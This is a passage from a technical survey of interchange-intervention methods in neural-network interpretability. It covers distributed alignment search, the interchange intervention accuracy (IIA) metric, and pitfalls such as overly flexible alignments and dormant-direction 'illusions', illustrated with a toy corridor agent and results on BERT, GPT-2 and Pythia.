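for every input x and every intervention that sets a part I of the network to a value i. The function τ translates the network's values into values of the high-level variables. This is another commuting condition, because intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model.

Interchange interventions test this condition only for latent values that the network computes from real inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines a weaker relation for this case, called interchange abstraction. The restriction has the advantage that each copied value has a known meaning, because it is the value the network computed for the donor.

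The swap should also reach every copy of the variable that the output depends on. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) discusses Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on Othello moves. Editing its representation of the board worked better at several layers than at one, probably because the network builds and uses that representation across many layers. In a recurrent agent, the latent passed from one step to the next contains all the copies if nothing else carries information from earlier steps. An LSTM is a recurrent network with two state vectors, and the swap has to include both. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) joins the two vectors before searching them for the variables of a symbolic program.

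### Colour against turn in the corridor

Suppose the corridor agent is halfway to the doors, and we hypothesise that part of its latent stores the key's colour. In the high-level model, the agent turns towards the door that matches the stored colour, using the layout shown on the sign in its own corridor. As before, let k be the key's colour and l the layout, each coded as +1 or −1, so the rewarded turn is k·l. Let D mark the donor's values and R the recipient's.

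After a swap, the high-level model's output is k_D·l_R, the turn for the donor's key in the recipient's corridor. If the copied part really stores the turn, the network outputs k_D·l_D, which matches only when the layouts are the same. If the part carries nothing, the network outputs its original turn, k_R·l_R, which matches only when the keys are the same. With independent colours and layouts, the four types of pair are equally common:

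| Donor compared with recipient | Predicted effect on the turn | Part stores colour | Part stores turn | Part carries nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same key, same layout | None | Match | Match | Match |
| Same key, other layout | None | Match | Mismatch | Match |
| Other key, same layout | Reversal | Match | Match | Mismatch |
| Other key, other layout | Reversal | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch |
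| IIA | | 100% | 50% | 50% |

For example, suppose the recipient has a red key and its red door is on the left, while the donor has a blue key and its blue door is on the left. Both would normally turn left. If the copied part stores the colour, the recipient now has "blue" in memory and turns right, where its blue door is. If the part stores the turn, the recipient gets "left" and still turns left.

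An IIA of 50% can therefore have several causes, and scoring each type of pair separately distinguishes them. If the part stores the turn, the swap fails whenever the layouts differ. If the part is irrelevant, the swap fails whenever the keys differ. If the swap destroys the agent's memory and leaves it guessing, it would score about 50% on each type of pair.

If each donor has the same layout as its recipient, the turn-storing network scores 100%, the same as a network that stores the colour. Colour and turn are interchangeable on these pairs, so testing more of them can't distinguish the two networks. The turn-storing network's score equals the share of same-layout pairs, so its IIA would be 90% on a test set in which 90% of pairs share a layout.

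Geiger and colleagues' 2021 method gives special weight to "impactful pairs", those for which the swap should change the output. In the corridor, these are the pairs with different keys. On impactful pairs alone, the colour-storing network scores 100%, the turn-storing network 50% and the irrelevant part 0%. Pairs with the same key and different layouts are still worth keeping, because a turn-storing network reverses its turn on them when it shouldn't.

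The experimenter can also test the rival hypothesis directly, with a high-level model whose variable is the turn. This model predicts k_D·l_D, so the turn-storing network scores 100% and the colour-storing network 50%. Comparing the two hypotheses' scores on the same balanced set of pairs is more convincing than reporting a high score for one.

Language models raise the same problem. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, test whether part of a model's latent stores the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The recipient question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The donor question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. If the part copied from the donor stores the position, the model should answer A, the recipient's fourth label. If it stores the label, the copy should push the answer towards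 D. If every question used the labels A to D in order, the test could not distinguish position from label, just as a test in a single layout can't distinguish colour from turn.

### The 2021 experiment

In Geiger and colleagues' main experiment, the task was to decide whether one English sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. An explicit algorithm generated the correct answers by working out the relation between matching phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread", and combining these relations step by step. The language model BERT, fine-tuned on the task, answered 88.5% of test examples correctly, compared with 46.3% for a bidirectional LSTM.

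To test whether BERT computed the same intermediate relations, they took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network labelled correctly and swapped activations between all of them, a million ordered combinations for each variable and location. They then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap, in either direction, gave the output the causal model predicted. They counted a group only if at least one of its swaps should have changed the answer.

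For almost every relation tested, there was a large group of this kind in BERT and a much smaller one in the LSTM. The best location for the relation between the two object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, above an adjective in the first sentence. Probes could decode this relation from almost all the locations tested, but most of those locations did not affect the answer as the high-level model predicted. The swaps therefore narrowed down where the network might use the relation.

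The corridor shows that a hypothesis can hold throughout a perfect group and still fail outside it. There are four kinds of episode, from two keys and two layouts. In the turn-storing network, the two kinds with the same layout form a group in which every swap fits the colour hypothesis. This group covers half of all inputs and includes swaps that should reverse the turn, so it passes the 2021 criterion. The colour hypothesis is correct within the group because colour determines the turn there, but it fails when the layout varies. The group's members therefore matter as much as its size, and an experimenter should look for a feature that they all share.

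### Learning where the variable is

The 2021 method searched a list of locations in the network and matched each variable to its own group of neurons. But a network can also spread one variable over many neurons, each of which helps to encode several other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find variables encoded this way.

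They illustrate the problem with another network that outputs "true" only if both inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. Its hidden neurons are a rotated copy of the inputs:

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Suppose the recipient's inputs are 0 and 1 and the donor's are 1 and 1. Replacing x₁ with the donor's value should make the recipient answer "true". But copying h₁ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer remains "false". If the experimenter first rotates both latents back by 20°, their coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Copying x₁ and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the answer becomes "true".

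The neuron-by-neuron alignment fails for only this one combination out of 16 when h₁ stands for x₁, and for one out of 16 when h₂ stands for x₂. An alignment that mixes up the variables can therefore still reach an IIA of 94%, and the failed pairs may be the only sign of the error.

For a larger latent, let A be a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. Swapping the variable along these directions gives

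z′ = z_R + AᵀA(z_D − z_R),

where z_R and z_D are the two latents. Multiplying by AᵀA keeps only the part of their difference that lies along the chosen directions, so everything perpendicular to them stays as it was in the recipient. DAS starts from random directions, makes the swap for many pairs, and compares the network's output with the high-level model's. It then adjusts the directions by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. The weights of the network don't change. The experimenter still chooses the layer and the number of directions.

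Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a task with four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is "true" if w and x match and y and z match, or if neither pair matches, that is, (w = x) = (y = z). They trained small networks to solve the task perfectly and tested three hypotheses about what the hidden layers store. Because the answer is true or false, an uninformative swap would give an IIA of about 50%.

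| Hypothesis, tested in the first layer of a 16-neuron network | Best IIA with DAS |
|---|---|
| Both equalities, w = x and y = z | 100% |
| Only the equality w = x | 90% |
| The identity of w | 52% |

A search over groups of neurons found an alignment that reached only 60% for the two equalities. In the same network's third layer, DAS reached at most 51%, perhaps because the network had already combined the equalities into an answer. These scores are the best of three runs and come from the training pairs, so they are somewhat inflated.

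### A relation or its ingredients

A network can have a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a relation without having computed that relation. The copied part may instead hold all the separate facts from which the relation follows, in which case swapping it also transfers the relation.

To check this, Geiger and colleagues searched for smaller subspaces inside the one DAS had found. In the network for comparing objects, they looked for the identity of w inside the subspace that stored the equality w = x. The IIA was 50% to 51%, so they concluded that the network stored the equality itself and no longer the objects.

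BERT gave the opposite result on a different language task. Each example had two sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the high-level model had a variable for whether the first word implies the second. In BERT's ninth layer, the IIA for this variable was 100%. But the part of the layer that stored the variable split almost perfectly into two smaller parts, one for each word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. BERT apparently still represented both words separately at this layer and computed their relation after it.

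The corridor agent could produce the same confusion if it memorised both the key and the layout at the first step and ignored the sign afterwards. If the copied part held both memories, the recipient would always make the donor's turn, and the turn hypothesis would score 100%. Copying only the key's colour would reveal the error, because the recipient would combine the donor's key with its own layout. The difference matters for the module labels, because if the latent stores the key and layout, the planner still has to choose the turn.

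### Failed and partial matches

DAS can also fail in a well-designed test. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry in arithmetic with four-digit numbers. The two problems in each pair differed in the carry into one column, so that exactly one digit of the answer should change. They had the same previous digit and the same carry out of the column, and the two directions of the swap were equally common. This design rules out several variables that could be mistaken for the carry.

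On held-out problems, the swap produced the exact predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for one version of the language model and 12.5% for another. These figures aren't comparable with the 50% in the corridor, where guessing is right half the time, because here the network has to produce a whole number and an unchanged answer counts as a failure. The result is strong evidence that the chosen directions don't control the carry, but weaker evidence that the network has no carry variable, which could be in another layer or spread over several positions.

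Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an IIA of 70% means that an explanation is mostly right or misleading. The network may use different procedures for different inputs, so that each high-level model describes the network on only some inputs.

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. They then ran DAS for several hypotheses in every layer. Up to layer 4, they could swap x, y or z separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the complete sum was left. In the layers between, no partial sum fitted perfectly, although x + y fitted better than y + z or x + z. They attribute this to GPT-2 processing its input in order, so that x is available when it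 processes y, but z is not.

Their solution is a combined causal model, which assigns each input to one of several high-level models. For example, a combined model might represent the network as adding x and y first when x is small, and y and z first when x is larger. Inputs that fit none of the candidates go to a trivial model, whose only intermediate variable is the final answer. The trivial model always has an IIA of 100% in these experiments, but it explains nothing about how the network computes the answer.

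This creates a trade-off between faithfulness, measured by IIA, and strength, which they define as

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs).

Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while assigning every input to one detailed model gives a strength of 1 but usually a lower IIA. To find the best compromise, Pîslar and colleagues record which swaps succeed between each pair of inputs. For each candidate model, they build up a large group of inputs whose average success stays above a chosen threshold. They keep the largest of these groups and repeat the search on the remaining inputs.

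The gains were clearest in a second task, evaluating short logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". The task has 64 possible inputs. In layer 10, single hypotheses could explain at most 50% of inputs with an IIA of 100%, while a combination of two explained 75% and another combination explained 88%. With an IIA threshold of 80%, single and combined hypotheses both covered all the inputs, so whether the combination looks necessary depends on the threshold.

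These percentages call for some caution because the method chooses the inputs after seeing which swaps succeed, and with only two possible answers, many swaps succeed by chance. For the corridor agent that stores the turn, the same procedure would assign the two kinds of episode that share one layout to the colour hypothesis, with perfect faithfulness. A combined model is more credible if a simple rule, fixed in advance or checked on new inputs, predicts which group each input belongs to.

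### Training a network to match the high-level model

One can also fix the alignment beforehand and train the network to match it, rather than look for an alignment in a network that is already trained. Geiger and colleagues (2022) call this interchange intervention training. Each training step makes a swap, takes the high-level model's output as the correct answer, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. In the small network with an IIA of 81.25%, one such step raised the IIA to 100% without changing any of the network's normal answers.

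One test of interchange intervention training used pictures of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions during training. A network trained in the ordinary way had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 88.8% on the training pictures but only 20.6% on the new combinations, where it also answered every question wrongly. With interchange intervention training, the IIA on new combinations was 94.9% and the accuracy of the answers was 93.9%. A network's IIA therefore applies only to the kinds of input from which the tested pairs were drawn.

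They also trained a network to guide an agent through a grid world. The network received a map and a command, such as to walk to a small red circle, and produced the whole sequence of actions. The high-level model had variables for the target's size, colour and shape, and for the horizontal and vertical distance to it. They assigned each variable to a fixed block of the network's latent.

| Test with new combinations | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with swaps | IIA, ordinary training | IIA, with swaps |
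|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 41.7% | 74.8% | 35.6% | 75.3% |
| Directions | 0% | 14.7% | 0% | 11.8% |

The version trained with swaps also learned to predict the variables from their blocks. Training on those predictions alone gave 39.5% accuracy for new sizes, so the swaps contributed most of that improvement. The low scores for new directions show that including a high-level model in the training objective doesn't guarantee that the network will follow it in every case. We also can't generalize from success here to agents trained without swaps, because their training doesn't push modules to match their labels in a comparable way.

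### The simulator as the high-level model

For an agent in a simulated environment, the true simulator can supply much of the high-level model. It stores variables such as a ball's position or a key's colour, and the experimenter can overwrite them. The experimenter saves the simulator's state in a donor episode and a recipient episode, copies one variable from the donor's state to the recipient's, and runs the simulator from the edited state. The same swap in the agent's latent should have the same effect on the module's output.

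For a dynamics model, the predicted output is the simulator's next observations and rewards. The simulator for the world model in *Compact but Moving* has eight variables, the positions and velocities of two objects. The paper's experiments change one or two velocity components and keep the earlier observations and the observation noise the same, so any later difference comes from the edit. For a planner, the high-level model also needs a rule for choosing actions, such as searching the simulator for the best action from the edited state. If several actions are equally good, the test should accept all of them, though this makes a chance match more likely.

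Copied variables can conflict with the rest of the state. In Breakout, the donor's ball might land inside one of the recipient's bricks. Such pairs are best left out, since neither the simulator's prediction nor the agent's would be meaningful. Hidden information is another problem. A poker agent can't be expected to change its bet when the experimenter swaps an opponent's unseen card in the simulator, so the right variable to swap is the agent's belief about the card.

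The simulator also stores only the variables that its programmers needed. In the corridor, it stores the key's colour and the layout but has no variable for which turn is rewarded. An experimenter who took every hypothesis from the simulator's memory would never test the rewarded turn. To include it, the experimenter has to define a new variable, compute its value from the others, and specify what happens when it changes.

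A successful swap is evidence that the agent represents the swapped variable, but not the high-level model's other variables, even if that model is an entire simulator. Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA is calculated using only the high-level model's output after the intervention, without checking its variables or causal graph. If swapping the ball's position in Breakout has the predicted effect, the simulator's correct calculation of the ball's velocity adds no evidence that the agent represents velocity. Testing that requires a separate alignment and separate swaps. A match also doesn't show that the agent computes its output in the same way as the high-level model. In the corridor, a planner that compares the key with the sign and one that looks up the answer in a four-row table respond identically to every swap of the colour.

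Muratore and Mathis use this fact to work without a full high-level model. Their method needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how the answer should change after a swap. It takes the expected answers from the unmodified network's outputs, including the wrong ones. On a standard benchmark, it did about as well as alignment search with labelled examples when both had the same data and training budget. Like DAS, it uses linear directions, because a more flexible alignment would make success less informative.

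### Interchange tests in agents

Published tests on agents have so far come close to this design without using all of it. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) swapped an agent's inventory between an early and a late moment of the same episode, keeping its health, surroundings and everything else unchanged. It compared all four combinations of inventory and surroundings in 10,000 episodes. Two predicted inequalities both held in 89.06% of them, or 89.96% after excluding the 100 episodes with identical inventories. The test swaps one variable and states a prediction, but it makes the swap in the observation, so it shows how the agent responds to its inventory but not where the latent stores it.

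Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, learn the high-level model from data. They add random disturbances to an agent's actions, record the effect on its total reward, and fit a simpler causal model that responds to the disturbances in a similar way. In tasks such as robot table tennis, this revealed biases and typical failures of the trained policies. The model's variables summarise the agent's behaviour in its environment, so they would still have to be aligned with the agent's latent before they could support a claim about it.

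*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on reaching a goal on a grid. The experiment copied activations into one run from another in which either the agent or the goal was in a different place. It used only pairs in which the model acted optimally in both runs and no action was optimal in both, so a successful swap had to change the action. The copied activations came from the text describing the grid, from only the cells that differed, or from the points just before and after the model's reasoning.

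Probes could decode the state of the grid, but copying activations in a single layer did not easily change what the model did. One explanation is that the information is spread over several layers, as in Othello-GPT, so the unswapped layers still encode the original position. Swapping several layers together would test this. The experiment recorded whether the action changed, but a damaged latent could also cause a change. A full interchange test would check whether the new action was one of the best actions for the swapped-in position, and report results separately for swaps that moved the agent and swaps that moved the goal.

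## How an interchange test can pass for the wrong reason

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends on the network, the high-level model and the alignment between them. When a search chooses the alignment, the alignment itself may perform part of the computation that the experimenter then attributes to the network. Even with a simple alignment, a swap can succeed by putting the network into a state it never reaches without intervention.

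### An alignment that computes the answer

Suppose a corridor agent's latent state has two coordinates, the rewarded turn t and the layout l, and its planner outputs t without ever using the key's colour. Copying t from a donor gives the colour hypothesis an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 50%, and swapping along the best single direction gives 62.5%.

A more flexible alignment can raise this to 100%. Let φ(t, l) = (t·l, l), which is invertible. Its first coordinate is the key's colour, k = t·l. The experimenter translates both latents with φ, copies the colour from donor to recipient, and translates the result back:

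(k_R, l_R) → (k_D, l_R) → (k_D·l_R, l_R).

The planner then outputs k_D·l_R, as the colour hypothesis predicts for every pair. Under that hypothesis the planner combines the colour with the layout, but here the inverse of φ did that. Switching the doors and the sign after the swap would expose the difference, because this planner would still output the stored turn.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an unrestricted alignment can do this very generally. Take any network and any high-level model that solves the same task. Some invertible alignment gives them an IIA of 100%, under five assumptions:

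- The possible inputs are countable, like all strings of text or all digital images of a given size.
- No two inputs produce the same latent in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some latent that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give every variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the alignment layer by layer:

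1. Recode every latent that a real run produces so that each coordinate, on its own, identifies the whole latent. A single real number has room for this because the inputs are countable.
2. Assign one coordinate to each variable of the high-level model. Since the coordinate identifies the input, it also determines the variable's value.
3. A swap can now produce a mixture of coordinates that no real run produces. Translate each such mixture back into an unused latent from which the network gives the answer that the high-level model predicts.

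The last step amounts to a lookup table of the high-level model's answers, stored in the alignment.

The assumptions are fairly easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. That assumption would fail for a corridor agent whose latent encoded only the turn. Two kinds of episode would share each latent, so no alignment could raise the colour hypothesis's score above 50%.

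### Alignments for networks that can't do the task

The theorem guarantees that such an alignment exists, but not that a search with limited data will find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignments of increasing flexibility: groups of neurons, linear directions as in distributed alignment search (DAS), and a reversible neural network, whose input can always be recovered from its output.

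Sutter and colleagues first returned to the task of comparing two pairs of objects. With linear alignments, the IIA for the two equalities fell substantially in the network's third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With reversible networks it was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer showed where the network kept the equalities. Chance is about 50%, but the most flexible alignments reached over 80% even on a network with random weights. The IIA for the identity of the first object, however, stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their reversible networks.

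The second task used Pythia, a family of language models. A model reads a text such as "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" and should continue with "Ana". The high-level model's one variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet Sutter and colleagues aligned the high-level model with all four sizes, and the alignment was perfect for models with random weights. The largest model began to master the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer alignment gave a near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint tested, including the one before training. These networks violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so alignments can succeed even where the proof doesn't apply.

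In Sutter and colleagues' main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the alignment's training data. When they used entirely different names for testing, they could no longer find a working alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the flexible alignment still worked perfectly and the linear one worked reasonably well. An experimenter should therefore withhold values of the variables as well as episodes. In a corridor with keys of many colours, this would mean fitting the alignment on red, blue and green keys and testing it on yellow and purple ones.

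An untrained copy of the agent can serve as a second control, as long as the experimenter repeats the entire search on it with the same data and tuning. If the untrained copy scores as high as the trained agent, the search was too flexible to test the hypothesis about the trained agent, although that hypothesis may still be true.

It also helps to fix the layer, the number of dimensions and the type of alignment before looking at any scores. Linear alignments are the usual choice, and in the 410-million-parameter model their IIA roughly followed the network's own accuracy during training. But it sometimes exceeded that accuracy, so even a linear alignment may learn part of the task.

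### Swaps along dormant directions

Linear alignments have another weakness. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with x but is disconnected, because its weight in the output is zero. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always 0.

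Let the recipient's input be 1 and the donor's 5, so that the latents are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Copying h₁ or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1. Now swap along the direction halfway between these two, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The donor's coordinate along v is 5/√2 and the recipient's is 1/√2, so the swap adds

(4/√2) · v = (2, 2, 0).

The new latent is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. The swap succeeds perfectly without changing the neuron that normally carries x. The disconnected neuron differs between donor and recipient, and the dormant neuron turns that difference into a change in the output. A search that rewards only correct outputs gives h₃ no advantage over v.

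Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence about two names. Other researchers had already traced how the model does this task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, and later heads read it there. They found no significant role for the layer 8 MLP, a block of neurons between the two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after it, then swapped the values along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders.

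The experiment measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model is indifferent between the right and wrong names on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one. All of these swaps should flip the answer, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of answers that flip.

| Part copied from the donor | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
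|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP's direction loses most of its effect once the disconnected part is gone, and copying the entire MLP slightly strengthens the preference for the right name. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. The MLP has plenty of disconnected directions because its output matrix turns 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions don't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect such directions in most MLPs between two parts of a network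 that communicate through the residual stream.

The same checks work on an agent. If the planner begins by multiplying the latent by a matrix W, one can split the learned direction into two perpendicular parts,

v = v_null + v_row, with W·v_null = 0,

and repeat the swap along v_row alone. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in bottlenecks, such as the residual stream, through which all the relevant information must pass. A recurrent agent's latent may be such a bottleneck. But that is not sufficient protection, since the hidden layer of their own three-neuron network is a bottleneck too.

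### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues call a success like the one along v an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as an ordinary consequence of how networks spread information over many neurons.

Their main objection is that the check can reject a direction that both sides consider genuine. In the three-neuron network, the genuine direction is h₃, or (0, 0, 1). The part of it that the output weights read is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap using this vector gives

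1 + 2·0.32 + 0.16 = 1.8

instead of 5, so 80% of the effect disappears.

This number depends on the vector's length, however. The formula for a swap assumes a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. After rescaling, the swap gives 5 again, so in this example the loss disappears, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase it. The misleading direction v also gives 5 after rescaling, because a single output depends on only one direction, and every other direction reduces to it. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in so small a network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

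Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They consider an IIA of 4% in a model that does the task with 91.6% accuracy a failure to find anything. They add that the preference can fall by about half without changing any answer, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this kind of criticism, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components that each shifted the preference by half would together reverse the answer.

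The disagreement is sharper over a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made a larger GPT-2 model output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that this aligns the network with a trivial high-level model, "return the donor's answer", and that a direction fitted to one pair will probably not work for others. They recommend fitting each direction on many examples and testing it on different ones.

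The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about whether a swap that works through a normally inactive route reveals something about the network. The answer seems fairly clear for a module's labelled role. If a swap makes the planner turn left by activating neurons that are inactive in every real episode, it shows that the planner can be controlled there, but not that it gets its information there when nobody intervenes.

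### Several explanations that all pass

Some ambiguity remains even when the alignment is linear, the data are new and no dormant neurons are involved. Suppose a network stores three numbers x, y and z in separate neurons and adds them in a single step. One hypothesis is that it adds x and y first. An interchange test of this hypothesis replaces the recipient's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the donor's. If the recipient is (1, 2, 3) and the donor is (8, 1, 6), the partial sum should change from 3 to 9, so the hypothesis predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. The swap adds 3 to each of the first two neurons, which gives (4, 5, 3) and an output of 12. The test passes even though the network never computes x + y as a separate step.

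The rival hypothesis, that the network adds y and z first, also passes. A swap along (0, 1, 1)/√2 gives (1, 3, 4) and an output of 8, which matches 1 + 7. Both hypotheses reach an IIA of 100% on all pairs of inputs, but the network computes neither partial sum. As with the word pairs in BERT, the latent still holds the individual inputs separately, and searching for x alone inside the copied part would reveal this.

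Trained networks have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough that one can list every candidate explanation. They found that several algorithms could be causally aligned with the same network, and that one algorithm could be aligned with different parts of its latent space. Several subsets of the network's connections could also produce the same behaviour, and a single subset could have several interpretations. A search that stops at the first good alignment would miss the alternatives.

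The natural safeguard is to test rival high-level models with the same search and budget. Sutter and colleagues did this for a task with three comparisons, A, B and C, where the answer is "true" if B holds and so does at least one of the others. One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "A or C" and combines it with B. The two always give the same answer, so only interventions can distinguish them. With linear alignments, the second algorithm had the higher IIA in the later layers, where the first algorithm's was close to 50%. With flexible alignments, both had almost perfect IIA in the main experiment, so the comparison no longer distinguished them.

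If several rival explanations pass, one can look for an intervention for which they predict different outcomes and that requires no new alignment, such as switching the corridor's doors halfway. If there is none, the result is a list of the explanations that passed. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework in which an explanation needs several complementary kinds of evidence rather than a single criterion.

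### Latents that no episode produces

A swap combines parts of two latents, and the result may be unlike any latent that the agent produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across many intervention methods. The difference can be harmless, for instance if it lies in a direction that later modules ignore, but it can be harmful if it triggers a mechanism that those modules don't use in real episodes. The paper proposes a modified loss for training alignments, which made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks.

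The distance from a patched latent to the nearest real one is an obvious measure of how unusual it is, but it is better to measure that distance only in the directions that the next module reads. In the three-neuron network, all real latents have the form (x, 0, x). The misleading swap produces (3, 2, 1), which is 2.45 from the nearest real latent, (2, 0, 2). The genuine swap produces (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from the nearest, (3, 0, 3), so it looks worse. When the disconnected neuron h₁ is left out, the genuine swap's distance falls to 0, because (0, 5) occurs naturally, while the misleading swap is still 2 away.

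Software for studying reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, includes an automatic check of this kind. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a library that fits a normal distribution to the real activations of each component, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((z′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z′ − μ)),

which takes into account how much the activations vary in each direction. By default it flags a patched activation if D exceeds 2. It then labels the divergence harmless if the patch's effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in outputs, and pernicious otherwise.

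Both rules could mislead if applied unchanged to an agent's latent. For a single normally distributed number, D exceeds 2 in about 5% of real cases. With ten dimensions it does so in about 95%, so the first rule would flag nearly every real latent. Computing D for real latents from held-out episodes and setting the threshold at, for example, the 95th percentile of those values would avoid this. Under the second rule, a large effect is suspicious, but a correct swap of an important variable should also have a large effect.

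A simulator allows a more direct comparison. To check a swap of the key's colour, the experimenter can rerun the recipient's episode with the same layout and steps but the donor's key, and encode it. If the alignment isolates the colour, the patched latent should be about as close to the latent from this rerun as two real latents from equivalent episodes are to each other. The experimenter can also report the IIA separately for patched latents near to and far from real ones. If only the distant ones give the predicted answers, the result is weak evidence about ordinary play.

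Realistic latents don't rule out the other errors. In the corridor agent that stores the turn and the layout, every swap through φ produces one of the four latents that occur in real episodes, but the alignment still does the planner's multiplication.

### The case for restricted alignments

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem in what are called triviality arguments. If any mapping from physical states to program states is acceptable, one can say that a rock runs a chess program. A common response is to restrict which mappings count. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites both this literature and the paper by Sutter and colleagues and, as its title indicates, still treats causal abstraction as a basis for explaining computation.

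Wu and colleagues offer a narrower defence of interchange interventions, saying that with an IIA of 100%, the high-level model faithfully explains the network's behaviour under the interventions performed. The theorem doesn't contradict this, but it shows that the claim may mean little when the alignment is unrestricted. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting, and their experiment with new names suggests that requiring generalisation removes at least some of the false successes. That experiment covers one task and one model size, so it is unclear how widely the remedy works.

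The restriction to linear alignments is harder to justify. It assumes networks store variables along straight directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some don't, including recurrent networks trained on sequences. Many agents are recurrent, so a linear search could miss a variable that the planner uses. A more flexible search could also find a variable that the planner doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, and advise choosing case by case.

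Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation has to be unique. Wu and colleagues accept that several high-level models can fit one network, and compare this to the expression x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways. Their position is reasonable if the aim is to predict what the network will do after a swap, but less satisfactory if the aim is to learn whether the encoder or the planner works out the turn, because two models that fit equally well may place that step in different modules.

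## Editing a latent state and letting the dynamics model run on

Interchange tests usually evaluate a swap by the module's next output. That suits a planner, which chooses an action, but a dynamics model is meant to predict a sequence of states. To test whether a module is a dynamics model, an experimenter can edit the latent state once, for example so that a ball moves faster, and let the module predict the following steps without further intervention. If it simulates the environment, its predictions should match the states that the true simulator produces for the faster ball.

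An edit can change the next output and still leave the predicted future alone. Suppose a latent contains a ball's position p and two copies of its velocity, v and w. A decoder shows w, while the dynamics model uses only v:

p′ = p + v, v′ = v, w′ = v.

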